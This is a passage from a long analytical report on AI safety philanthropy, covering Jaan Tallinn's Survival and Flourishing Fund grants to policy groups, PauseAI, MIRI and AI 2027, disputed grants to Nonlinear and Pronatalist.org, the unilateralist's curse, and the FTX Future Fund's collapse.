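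In California, outside groups can formally co-sponsor a bill, which usually means they help write it and organize support. The AI Policy Institute contributed polls showing that voters favored SB 1047. Opponents objected to the wording of the questions, as often happens when an advocacy group runs a poll.

SB 53 is the best evidence that Tallinn's money helped to change the law, since SFF supported two of its co-sponsors in the year it passed. But the groups were not solely responsible. Newsom had commissioned an expert report after vetoing SB 1047, the new bill required much less of companies, and Anthropic endorsed it. Tallinn was also paying for laws that would bind Anthropic, which he partly owned. That counts against the suspicion that he funds only what suits his investments, though the evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had opposed the bill.

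### OpenAI's subpoenas

Lobbying against a large company's wishes can also bring legal costs. In 2025 Elon Musk was suing OpenAI to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. As part of that case, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the Midas Project (a small watchdog group) and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

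In August a sheriff's deputy served papers on Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, at his home. Calvin said OpenAI wanted to know about Encode's funders and any contact with Musk, and also demanded his private messages about SB 53, a bill California's legislature was still considering. He denied that Musk funded Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, so it was reasonable to ask who was behind it. That could justify the questions about Musk, but it is a much weaker reason to ask for messages about a state bill.

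A subpoena like this can affect a donor in two ways. First, a group may have to hand over its donors' names and emails. Tallinn had less to lose from this than an anonymous donor, since SFF had already published its grants to Encode, the Midas Project and Legal Advocates, but his private correspondence with a grantee could still have embarrassed him.

The second is money, since SFF's 2024 grant to the Midas Project was $31,000, which a dispute over documents could easily use up. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, also said that insurers had refused to cover it because of the subpoena. A funder that wants small groups to challenge large companies may have to pay for lawyers as well as lobbyists. Still, the subpoenas did not deter SFF's donors from supporting Legal Advocates. In 2026 SFF recommended $287,000 and a matching pledge of $172,000 from Tallinn for the group, up from $150,000 in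 total the year before. It also recommended $553,000 from Moskovitz.

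## PauseAI, MIRI and campaigns aimed at the public

The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to create a regulator, whereas PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI and appeal to the public as well as to politicians. Policy institutes mostly write for officials and propose measures governments could adopt now. PauseAI and MIRI expect today's governments to refuse a halt, so they try to change what voters and officials are willing to consider.

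PauseAI and MIRI are a harder choice for a cautious donor because the halt they call for would stop the main work of several very large companies, and because a campaign that depends on publicity cannot ensure that all of it is favorable. SFF has supported both groups, but in 2024 it gave nothing in its main round to PauseAI's American counterpart.

### PauseAI's protests

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 on the chat platform Discord. Volunteers then formed national groups, more than 15 of them by mid-2026. PauseAI wants governments to agree to a binding treaty that pauses advanced general-purpose AI until people know how to keep it under control. The organization ran for its first three years on less than $600,000 in total.

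In February 2026 about 300 people marched in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI organized the march with groups more concerned about AI's present harms, and called it the largest AI safety protest so far. The march was small for a political protest, but the BBC covered it, and newspapers used pictures of the placards to illustrate articles about public worry over AI. In the same month PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament, attended by eight members, including Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the EU's AI Act through the Parliament. PauseAI reported that the event led him to suggest adding conditional limits on AI development to the Act's code of practice. Although only a suggestion, this was a more specific result than press coverage.

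PauseAI can measure participation more easily than influence. Its first coordinated campaign produced thousands of emails to politicians in fourteen countries, and its French branch has more than a hundred paying members. PauseAI could not track such numbers before it introduced an email tool in 2026, so earlier funders had little evidence to judge it by.

PauseAI also has to worry about what its supporters do. National groups must accept a charter and a code of conduct, and the central office can take away their right to use the name. In a list of risks, PauseAI warned that an association with violence would be catastrophic if it did not respond quickly, and promised to break publicly with anyone who advocates violence.

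These controls do not cover PauseAI US, a legally separate organization with its own leaders. When PauseAI appealed for money in 2026, one forum user objected that nobody could evaluate it without considering the US group's actions. PauseAI replied that the two were distinct and that it would say more about their history later. A donor to either group takes on some reputational risk from the other, because few newspaper readers will know there are two.

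### MIRI's turn to the public

MIRI spent about two decades on technical research into how to build highly capable AI safely, then concluded that the research would not succeed in time. MIRI (2024) aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems. It also asked governments to prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to stop development later if they choose to.

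Several people advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and to save its credibility for winnable fights. It refused, arguing that plenty of other groups already did this and that many of their employees privately agreed with MIRI but said something weaker in public. MIRI also thought that a mild message could never motivate the drastic policy it wanted. It accepted that some people might stop inviting it to meetings as a result. It did not plan to organize protests, which it thought other groups could do better.

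The main product of this strategy was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI (2025) reported that it reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list and that the authors' interviews had drawn millions of views. Its supporters ranged from former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke to former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. Some journalists called it essential and others dismissed it. The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

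Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI did not name them and said it was too early to judge the book's effect. MIRI also published a draft treaty, and its chief executive testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. The book clearly reached people, but there is much less evidence that it changed what governments do.

The two campaigns have since broadened their appeal in similar ways. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news channel that also covers jobs, robots and privacy, in the hope that readers drawn by those subjects will become interested in extinction risk. PauseAI's second coordinated campaign starts with the threat to people's jobs. Starting with jobs probably attracts more of the public, but one of PauseAI US's donors thought some funders would like it less.

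### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its best-known work is the AI 2027 scenario. Thomas Larsen, who had co-founded and then left the Center for AI Policy, was one of the scenario's writers.

AI 2027 is a forecast, not a call for a halt, though it has two endings, and humanity fares much worse in the one where companies keep racing. A donor can defend it as research, which makes it less risky to fund than a protest. Lightcone reported 9 million views, more than PauseAI or MIRI has claimed for any single publication. But that figure includes people who viewed the page for only a few seconds, and nobody has measured how many readers changed their minds.

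### What SFF gave

The table lists the amounts that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended from Tallinn in its main rounds. It leaves out speculation grants.

| Group | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | none | none | $1,017,000 |
| PauseAI Deutschland | none | none | $38,000 |
| PauseAI US | none | none | none |
| MIRI | $54,000 | matching pledge of $1,607,000 | none |
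| AI Futures Project | $505,000 | $1,535,000, plus a matching pledge of $500,000 | $1,305,000 |

Tallinn took a risk on the AI Futures Project by funding it before AI 2027 appeared. He gave it much more once it had an audience.

MIRI's support grew about thirtyfold in the year the book came out, when two of its leaders also served as Recommenders. But MIRI would get the money only if it raised the same amount elsewhere by the end of December. Donors gave $514,853 by Christmas Eve and almost $1.3 million more in the last week, including $582,427 on the final day. The deadline may have encouraged them, though American charities often receive many donations at the end of the tax year anyway.

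The total came to $3.4 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), short of the $6 million MIRI had hoped for. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave MIRI $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave it $10 million. Moskovitz's gift was six times as large as SFF's match, so by then MIRI no longer depended on a donor with as much freedom as Tallinn. Even before these gifts, MIRI was not close to collapse, since it expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserve after spending about $7.1 million that year.

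MIRI wants donors who will support speculative work. In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a forum discussion of the appeal, a staff member explained that MIRI wanted to try many odd projects, each with a small chance of success, without fully justifying every one. This is a reasonable way to look for a rare large success, but it means a donor can't treat a failed project as evidence of bad judgment, and may take years to notice if MIRI's judgment is bad.

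Tallinn's 2026 grant was far more important for PauseAI. PauseAI had expected to run out of money in October 2026 and estimated that it needed $300,000 a year to survive, or about $1 million to hire more organizers and expand into Asia. Tallinn's $1,017,000 would pay for a year of the larger plan, and Moskovitz added a smaller grant. The two grants total more than PauseAI had spent since it began.

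### Why PauseAI US got nothing

PauseAI US organizes protests outside AI companies' offices and lobbies Congress. Its founder, Holly Elmore, is a biologist who used to study wild animal welfare. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore recalled that small donations and a grant from the Lightspeed program had helped her start campaigning full-time. She noted that many charitable funders exclude political groups.

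In 2024 several SFF Speculators gave PauseAI US early grants, but the group received nothing in the main round. Elmore had not expected this, and the group had only enough money to last until the end of the year. It wrote "SFF main round did us dirty!" in its appeal on the funding platform Manifund.

SFF did not publish a reason. Under the S-process, one enthusiastic Recommender can usually secure a grant, so the result suggests that none of the twelve considered PauseAI US one of the best uses of their share. The Speculators who had supported it may also have lost part of their budgets.

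Some forum users suspected a conflict of interest because Tallinn had invested in Anthropic and in DeepMind, which Google later bought. Others replied that he does not usually vote on SFF's grants. Two years later he supported PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt Anthropic's most advanced work, and this is better evidence against the suspicion.

The evaluators may simply have had doubts about PauseAI US. It had three full-time employees and was still building its website and legal structure. But Elmore, who admitted she was biased, argued at the time that it was better run than PauseAI Global, which had no full-time staff and relied on volunteer leaders. By 2026 PauseAI Global had a paid executive team, which may help explain why SFF's evaluators chose it.

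PauseAI US raised $100,000 from its appeal, but $90,000 of it came from one supporter, Greg Colbourn, who donated a bitcoin. Colbourn was disappointed that large AI safety funders still concentrated on technical work. PauseAI US had annual costs of about $300,000, and its new source of money was also uncertain.

### Public pressure or quiet work

PauseAI argues that politicians already hear good arguments about AI but have no reason to act on them, so it wants more voters to press them on the issue. At its Brussels conference, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with its position but asked for more public support. An expert can convince someone like her in an hour, but she would still have to oppose an industry that her government wants to attract, over an issue her voters never write to her about.

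PauseAI concedes that countries restricted human cloning without a mass movement. It thinks AI is different because companies and governments have much more to gain from continuing to develop it. That is plausible, but it also means the movement would have to be very large, and PauseAI's biggest march drew 300 people.

Like the campaigners, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy thinks that if anyone built superintelligence under anything like current conditions, it would probably kill or disempower everyone. He has held this view since 2010. He said that he sounds less certain than Yudkowsky mainly because he is less certain, not because of social pressure. He wants people who hold Yudkowsky's view to argue for it "loudly and repeatedly".

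But he doubted that arguments could achieve much while the evidence was unclear and AI had caused few deaths. He credits most of the progress so far to people who worked quietly on government AI safety institutes, the EU's code of practice, companies' safety policies and export controls.

Muehlhauser also acknowledged that writing about AI risk had influenced many of these people years earlier, which makes it hard to divide the credit. If an essay by Yudkowsky persuaded someone to work on export controls, part of the success is due to public argument, even if the essay had no visible effect for a decade. This is a stronger argument for MIRI's books and AI 2027 than for marches, because the people Muehlhauser describes were influenced by what they read.

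Campaigners have a better case for protest if public opinion can change suddenly. PauseAI expects that some shocking event will briefly make strong laws possible, and that only an organization that already exists can use the opportunity. It has tried responding rapidly to an event once, sending volunteers material about Anthropic's Claude Mythos when the company announced the model in April 2026. Volunteers said the material helped them explain the news to people they knew. This showed that PauseAI could respond quickly, but not that it could get a law passed.

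There is little direct evidence on whether arguments about AI risk change minds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which 111 AI experts read short texts on AI safety. They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They liked an excerpt from the computer scientist Stuart Russell best. Experts have usually heard the arguments before, so the general public might respond more strongly to a bestseller or a long interview.

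### Do radical groups discredit moderate ones?

A foundation that funds many causes might decline to fund PauseAI for fear that it will make every AI safety group look extreme. PauseAI US, by contrast, told donors that most of its benefit would probably come from making moderate measures easier to pass, because calls to halt AI make calls for audits sound mild. Social scientists call either result a radical flank effect.

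Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 people in total. Each participant read about an invented activist group, and the researchers varied its agenda and its tactics separately. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels from cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it.

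The table gives the average support for that moderate group. The two experiments used different scales.

| First group's agenda | First group's tactics | Animal rights | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate | Radical | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical | Moderate | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical | Radical | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments, a small effect that would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of support to about the 56th. Participants saw the moderate group as less extreme by comparison and identified with it more. A radical agenda had no reliable effect on support for the moderate group.

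PauseAI and MIRI combine a radical agenda with moderate tactics. The experiments therefore give a foundation little reason to fear that a demand to halt AI will turn the public against other groups. But the experiments weaken PauseAI US's claim that it helps those groups, because only radical tactics had that effect. PauseAI might even benefit from the contrast if a more disruptive group appeared.

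In the animal rights experiment, a radical agenda reduced support for the group that held it by roughly one standard deviation. That agenda was to end all use of animals for food, which would change nearly everyone's life. Halting the development of more powerful AI would take away little that people use now, so PauseAI could lose less support for proposing it.

Real campaigns last longer than an online experiment. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) studied 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight German news outlets. They used a language model, checked against human ratings, to classify attitudes toward Fridays for Future, a moderate climate group. They then tested whether those attitudes changed after coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads and vandalized property. To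 allow for other changes over time, they compared any shift with the one that followed coverage of Fridays for Future itself.

Articles about Fridays for Future were more favorable when Last Generation had received more coverage in the previous 30 days, in both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. Readers' comments became more favorable in left-leaning outlets and less favorable in right-leaning ones. The benefits did not last, and over the longer term the comments in left-leaning outlets became less favorable than the comparison predicted. People who comment on news articles are not typical voters, and the study cannot fully separate the effects of the protests from those of other events. The political split still matters for AI safety groups because they need votes from both parties in Congress.

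PauseAI's marches resemble the authorized demonstrations of Fridays for Future much more than Last Generation's blockades, so this study also mostly concerns tactics that PauseAI rejects. Neither study looked at legislators or their staff, and an aide who has dealt with an angry protester may react differently from someone reading about an invented group. In the first section's example, a scandal at a protest group destroyed 10% of the value of other organizations' work. These studies don't support a figure that large, but they did not measure the trust between lobbyists and officials, which is probably what a scandal would damage.

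Opponents can also try to persuade the public that radical and moderate groups are the same, which is easier when the groups share a donor. Simpson and colleagues expected this tactic to weaken any benefit to the moderates. Climate activism has a comparable funder. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* notes that the US-based Climate Emergency Fund has paid part of the costs of many small groups that use disruptive protest. A fund that supports only such groups gives critics no direct link to moderate ones. Tallinn's money, however, goes to both PauseAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a much more conventional research institute, and both appear in SFF's public table.

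## Two disputed grants: Nonlinear and Pronatalist.org

A donor who doesn't fear controversy will sometimes fund things that a more cautious donor would avoid. Critics of Tallinn's giving could cite two grants from 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $599,000 for Nonlinear, an AI safety group whose former employees later accused its founders of mistreating them, and $482,000 for Pronatalist.org, which campaigns for people to have more children. Nonlinear's grant was the third largest in its round, and Pronatalist.org's was the sixth largest in the next round. SFF's table lists both grants as general support and shows no later grant to either group.

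### What happened at Nonlinear

Emerson Spartz describes Nonlinear as an incubator for projects on existential risks, threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. He ran it with his brother Drew and with Kat Woods, who had worked in charities for about a decade. The three lived together and moved between rented houses in different countries once or twice a month. One of their projects, The Nonlinear Library, used text-to-speech software to turn posts from rationalist and effective altruist forums into podcasts. It released thousands of episodes and stopped when the forums started their own audio channels.

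The allegations came from Ben Pace, who worked at Lightcone. In early 2023 Woods and Drew Spartz asked to visit an office that Lightcone ran. Two people told Pace, who handled applications, that former employees had had terrible experiences with the pair. He spent 100 to 200 hours investigating and interviewed 10 to 15 people. In September he published the accounts of two women he called Alice and Chloe, who had lived and worked with the founders, in *Sharing information about Nonlinear* (Pace, 2023). Nonlinear replied in December with *Nonlinear's evidence debunking false and misleading claims* and an appendix of about 200 pages.

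| Subject | What Pace reported | What Nonlinear replied |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | About $1,000 a month and no legal employment | Chloe had a written contract, and travel and living costs brought her package to about $70,000 a year |
| Isolation | The founders discouraged contact with family and partners and refused requests to live apart | Alice lived apart for two of her four months, and Chloe's boyfriend lived with the group for two of her five |
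| Drugs | Woods asked Alice to carry illegal drugs across a border | Woods asked for legal medicine from a pharmacy |
| Driving | The founders encouraged Chloe to run daily errands by car without a license | No reply in its summary of the main claims |
| Retaliation | Both women feared the founders would punish them for speaking out | Woods warned Alice only that she would answer false stories with the truth |

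Pace told readers that he had mostly searched for negative information and had not tried to weigh Nonlinear's good and bad sides. After publishing, he paid Alice and Chloe $5,000 each from his own money for their time and courage. He had a three-hour call with the founders before publishing, but Nonlinear complained that he then refused to look at screenshots that would have disproved some of the claims. Nonlinear disputed at least 85 of the claims.

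Nonlinear explained the complaints by saying that both women had long-standing mental health problems and that Alice had accused many earlier employers of abuse. It conceded that such a history could not show that every accusation was false. The history helps explain why people who knew both sides disagreed about whom to believe, but it has little bearing on Chloe's credibility, which hardly anyone Pace spoke to had questioned.

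Both sides agree that the two women lived with their employers and received little of their pay in cash. Pace accepted that Nonlinear had mostly paid what it promised. Nonlinear paraphrases Woods as telling Alice that Alice's career would end if the truth about her came out. Even by the founders' account, quitting meant losing a home and most of an income at once, and complaining afterwards carried a risk. The stories about drugs and isolation are still disputed, and no court has ruled on them.

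### What SFF could have known about Nonlinear

SFF made its recommendation in the first half of 2022, when Alice and Chloe were still working for Nonlinear or had only just left, and neither had complained in public. An evaluator who searched for Emerson Spartz's name could have found press coverage of an old lawsuit, in which a teenager tried to get out of a business deal with him over a popular Twitter account, and harsh employee reviews of a company he used to run. These findings might justify a few phone calls, but they are a weak reason to reject an AI safety project. Most of the references Pace collected a year later were still positive.

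Given what the evaluators could have known, supporting Nonlinear was a reasonable risk, but $599,000 looks like too much. Spartz was paying for most of Nonlinear himself, with money from his earlier internet businesses, and by the time Pace wrote, only one person had been through the incubator. SFF's grant was about forty times as large as the $15,000 Open Philanthropy had given Nonlinear in January 2022. There may have been a good plan for the money, but SFF didn't publish one.

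Outside scrutiny probably would not have caught the problem in time. Few journalists would spend 150 hours on an organization this small, as Pace's investigation did. SFF could not have spent that long on each of the 32 grants it recommended in that round, since doing so would have taken 4,800 hours, more than two years of full-time work. A much quicker check was available. Nonlinear's money went through a charity called Rethink Charity USA, and such intermediaries can ask to see employment contracts and payroll records before they pay. Those records would have shown how unusual the jobs were, though not how the founders treated anyone.

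The scrutiny that did happen was partly luck, since it began with a request for desk space. It also came from another of Tallinn's grantees. SFF recommended $1,733,000 for Lightcone in the first half of 2023, while Pace was investigating a group that Tallinn had also funded. There is no sign that this deterred him, and his position helped him, because frightened people were more willing to talk to someone they had friends in common with. But such scrutiny is an odd thing to rely on, because a Lightcone employee with less nerve, or a grantee closer to running out of money, might have decided not to investigate.

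In the second half of 2023, SFF recommended $113,000 for the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team, which takes complaints from people in the movement about one another. Paying for such a team seems better than waiting for the next visitor, though it also depended on Tallinn's money.

If Pace was right, Alice and Chloe suffered most of the harm and needed months to recover. The founders suffered most of it if Nonlinear was right, since they described sleepless nights and invitations withdrawn over false rumors. Tallinn lost little either way. His money probably didn't pay for the events in dispute, because Spartz covered most of the costs and the grant came near the end of the two women's time at Nonlinear.

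Tallinn's freedom to take reputational risks had almost nothing to do with his grant to Nonlinear. Open Philanthropy, which had other programs to protect, had also supported the group. The trouble was how the founders ran a workplace, and a funder worried about bad press was no more likely to spot that than Tallinn's evaluators were.

### What Pronatalist.org wanted

Unlike Nonlinear, Pronatalist.org had a visible potential for controversy from the start. Its founders, Malcolm and Simone Collins, are a married couple from Pennsylvania who used to work in technology and venture capital. They believe that falling birth rates will cause societies around the world to collapse. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, they argued that the United States cannot solve the problem through immigration from Latin America, because birth rates there have also dropped below the level that keeps a population stable.

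They also aimed a pitch at people like SFF's evaluators. On his Effective Altruism Forum profile, Malcolm Collins wrote that he wanted to preserve the kind of person who becomes an effective altruist. He thought such people had so few children that the movement might die out.

The obvious flaw in this grant as a use of AI safety money is how long it would take to have an effect. A child born because of a 2022 campaign would still be in primary school in 2030, and Tallinn gives mainly because he fears what AI could do within the next few years or decades. A Recommender who expected AI to develop slowly might have found birth rates more pressing. Even then, it isn't clear what $482,000 could add to a cause that Elon Musk was already promoting to his very large audience.

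Neither Tallinn nor SFF appears to have explained the grant. SFF says in general terms that its evaluators may support work outside its funders' priorities, and under its rules one enthusiastic Recommender can be enough for a grant. The table does not show whether that happened here.

### The press coverage

The Collinses seek attention. Simone Collins told a reporter that her outfit, a bonnet with chunky glasses, was "intentionally cringe", according to Ocean State Media's *They Say They Want Americans to Have More Babies*. Their efforts led newspapers in several countries to profile them. In May 2024 a Guardian journalist saw Malcolm Collins hit his two-year-old son in the face for misbehaving, and the coverage turned much more hostile.

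The most serious criticism concerned which people they wanted to have children. A reporter from HOPE not hate, a British group that investigates the far right, met the couple undercover in 2023. The group's *Breed or Die* quotes Malcolm Collins admitting that their campaign targets elites, though they tell journalists otherwise. He later replied that he had meant only their marketing. The couple had also screened embryos for their third and fourth children, with predicted IQ as their top priority. They had spoken at a conference organized by a far-right activist and recommended a book that claims black children do worse at school for genetic reasons. They reject racism and the label of eugenics, and Malcolm Collins said they regretted promoting the book. Despite the criticism, they have advised the Trump administration on how to raise the birth rate, according to Baxter's *They became the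 internet's most hated couple with their pronatalist lifestyle*.

Karpf, in *Keeping up with the Collinses*, named Tallinn and his donation of nearly half a million dollars. Karpf argued that gifts like this were one reason the press took the couple seriously, since reporters treat a large sum from a famous investor as evidence of a growing movement. He added that $500,000 means about as much to a tech billionaire as $50 does to anyone else. If he is right, Tallinn's grant, besides paying for staff and a website, gave the Collinses credibility that the same amount from thousands of small donors might not have. SFF's evaluators had no place to record that effect.

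### Whether the grant was foreseeably bad

Most of the damaging reports came after the grant, but the risk was easy to see. In November 2022, during the half-year of SFF's round, a long press profile described the couple's interest in genetics and their plan for their descendants to eventually outnumber everyone else. Simone Collins also said in a text message that FTX's collapse had made their faction 100 times more likely to become dominant in effective altruism. The evaluators may have decided before they could read this, but they would still have known that the couple sought publicity professionally.

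The spillover formula shows why a multi-cause foundation would have declined the grant. With these founders, p, the chance of bad publicity, is close to 1. If the publicity destroyed only 0.1% of the value of a funder's other work (s), a foundation with $500 million of other work would lose about $500,000, which is more than the grant. A donor with $30 million of other grants would lose about $30,000. The foundation might also expect a higher s than usual, because health ministries in poor countries have good reason to distrust a funder linked to people whom critics call eugenicists.

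So a cautious funder would have refused, and rightly, though partly for a reason that has little to do with whether the campaign would work. Outside scrutiny would have caught this problem without 200 hours of investigation or a frightened source. Anyone unconnected with SFF who read the application for an hour would have asked why a donor worried about AI was paying for it.

### Did it hurt AI safety groups?

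There is no visible sign that the Pronatalist.org grant harmed AI safety funding or advocacy. HOPE not hate's investigation, the most damaging piece about the couple behind the organization, doesn't mention Tallinn. No AI safety group has publicly blamed the grant for a lost donor or a canceled meeting. SFF gave considerably more in 2023 than in 2022, and groups it supported later helped pass state laws.

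Some of the embarrassment reached effective altruists. *Pronatalism is the latest Silicon Valley trend* (Munn, 2024) connected the couple's ideas with effective altruism. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one user had already warned that the Collinses might try to take over the movement, and pointed out that SFF was funding them. Others replied that people should argue with pronatalists' claims instead of issuing warnings about them. Moskovitz and Habryka had the same disagreement in 2024.

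Gradual damage to reputation is harder to rule out, because a legislator's aide who stops returning calls rarely explains why. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) accuses the rationalist community of having nurtured race science and abusive experiments, and argues that this history matters now that its former members want the public to trust them on AI. A critic making that case could cite both grants, as well as the guest list at Manifest or the Future of Life Institute's dealings with a foundation tied to the far-right Swedish newspaper Nya Dagbladet. Removing the two grants would therefore barely weaken the case. The Pronatalist.org grant most clearly hurt the applicants who would otherwise have received the $482,000.

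### When one yes is enough

Both grants raise the problem of the unilateralist's curse, the danger that the most optimistic of several people will act alone and be wrong. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named and analyzed it.

Suppose a project's true value is −1, so it does slightly more harm than good. Each funder's estimate has a standard error of 1, which means that about two-thirds of estimates land within 1 of the truth. A funder backs the project if its estimate is above zero, so it has to be too optimistic by more than one standard error. That happens 16% of the time. With five independent funders, the chance that at least one backs it is

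1 − 0.84⁵ = 58%

In this example, adding funders makes the outcome worse because it creates more chances for someone to be wrong, even though nobody is careless or selfish.

Bostrom and his colleagues suggested that people in this position should lean toward what the group would decide. If at least three of the five funders had to agree, the harmful project would get money only 3% of the time, while a good project, worth +1, would still get it 97% of the time. This rule works well only if the funders' mistakes are independent, because errors that come from a shared exaggerated fear don't cancel out.

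If all five funders are so worried about bad publicity that each marks every controversial project down by 2, the good project looks like a −1 to a typical funder.

| Who has to agree | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets money | Good project gets money when all five share the fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single funder | 16% | 84% | 16% |
| Any one of five | 58% | over 99% | 58% |
| At least three of five | 3% | 97% | 3% |

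Majority rule works best when the funders' errors are independent, and blocks nearly everything good when they all fear the same thing. That is the argument for having a donor like Tallinn. If one donor without the fear joins the five who have it, and any of the six can act alone, a good project's chance of being funded rises from 58% to 93%, and a harmful project's rises from under 1% to 16%. If good and harmful projects matter equally, the extra donor does more good than harm unless harmful applications are more than about twice as common as good ones.

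Nobody knows that ratio for controversial AI safety projects, but a donor can improve his odds by finding out why other funders said no. If a foundation refused a group to protect its own malaria program, he learns almost nothing about the group. If it refused because it thought the plan would fail, he should take that seriously, and if four funders reached that view independently, he should probably refuse too. The Center for AI Policy's rejections show how hard it is to tell these cases apart from outside, since some funders gave no reason and others had relied on the same few people's opinions.

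## The FTX Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute

Two other AI safety funders have depended on a single donor about as heavily as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) depends on Tallinn. The FTX Future Fund gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. Most of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) money since 2021 has come from one gift by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The Future Fund's grantees suffered because of their donor, while FLI got into trouble over a group it had promised to fund.

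### How the Future Fund gave so quickly

The Future Fund launched in February 2022 and planned to distribute between $100 million and $1 billion that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. Even the lower figure was more than five times the total from SFF's rounds in 2022. By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. About $20 million was for AI, and the rest for pandemic prevention, effective altruism, economic growth and other areas.

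| Method | Who chose the projects | Grants and investments | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff grants | The fund's own team | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |
| Regranting | Outsiders, with the team's approval | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open call | The team, from over 1,700 applications | 69 | $27 million | $390,000 |

Regranting means giving other people a budget and letting them pick the grants. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* explained that large funders don't always know about the best opportunities. The fund started with 21 regrantors and had more than 100 by April, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. The team checked each proposed grant for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, usually within 72 hours.

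Regrantors had much the same job as SFF's Speculators. One enthusiastic regrantor could start a grant, which invites the unilateralist's curse, but the fund's team could still block it. The fund also paid regrantors partly according to how much they gave, which rewarded them for making grants. It kept the full list of regrantors private. Forum users who defended this secrecy thought a public list would bring regrantors a lot of flattery and tailor-made proposals, but the secrecy also kept outsiders from checking for favoritism.

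Regranting received a lot of attention but accounted for less than a quarter of the money. A handful of staff chose the 25 grants that made up more than half of it.

### Political donations

Bankman-Fried and his colleagues also spent heavily on elections, separately from the Future Fund. He openly gave about $40 million in the 2022 campaign, mostly to help Democrats, while another FTX executive, Ryan Salame, gave more than $20 million to help Republicans. Much of Bankman-Fried's money went to Protect Our Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited amounts on US elections but cannot give to candidates). It spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a researcher with ties to effective altruism, who lost a Democratic primary in Oregon.

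Voters could not always see who was paying. Protect Our Future at first reported $14 million from Prime Trust, a financial technology company in Nevada. According to a Politico report quoted by Election Law Blog, Prime Trust then denied the money was its own, and the money had come from the billionaire founder of a crypto exchange. Salame and a third executive, Nishad Singh, later pleaded guilty to campaign finance crimes.

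A biologist with a Future Fund grant had no say in the donor's political spending. But because the same donor funded her work, critics could easily present the charity and the politics as one operation after FTX collapsed.

### The collapse and the grantees

FTX had secretly passed billions of dollars in customer deposits to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, FTX could not pay them. The Future Fund's team resigned on November 10, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reported that the team expected the fund to be unable to honor many of the grants it had committed to. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

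The exact amount grantees received is unclear. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* cites a Reuters report that the fund had spent $132 million. That matches the fund's June total for grants made, which does not separate money paid from money promised. Groups had also planned around the hundreds of millions they expected in later years, and that money disappeared too.

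The Deep Dive describes some grantees as having no funding and others as having money they were afraid to spend. The second group feared that FTX's bankruptcy estate would demand repayment, as it later did from Lightcone. Suppose a charity received $500,000 in May and had spent $300,000 on salaries by November. If the estate claimed the full amount, the charity would owe $300,000 more than it had, and each further payroll would increase the shortfall. A cautious director would stop work even though the grant had arrived in full. Some grantees also doubted their right to keep money that might belong to FTX's customers.

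Even groups that had never applied to the Future Fund now had to compete for a smaller pool of money with everyone who had lost a grant, and Open Philanthropy raised its standard for some kinds of grants. Bankman-Fried had been effective altruism's most famous supporter, so its organizations had to answer questions about him whether or not he had funded them.

### Nobody checked the donor

Better screening of grants could not have prevented any of this, because the trouble was in the business that supplied the money. The grantees would have lost just as much if every project had been excellent. The spillover formula also leaves out the damage a funder can do to its grantees.

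The formula would also have predicted a much more cautious donor, because Bankman-Fried's company depended on its customers' trust and he had far more to lose from a scandal than Tallinn did. He gave boldly anyway, perhaps because generosity was good for business. According to Reynolds's article, he had tried to brand himself as the world's "most generous billionaire".

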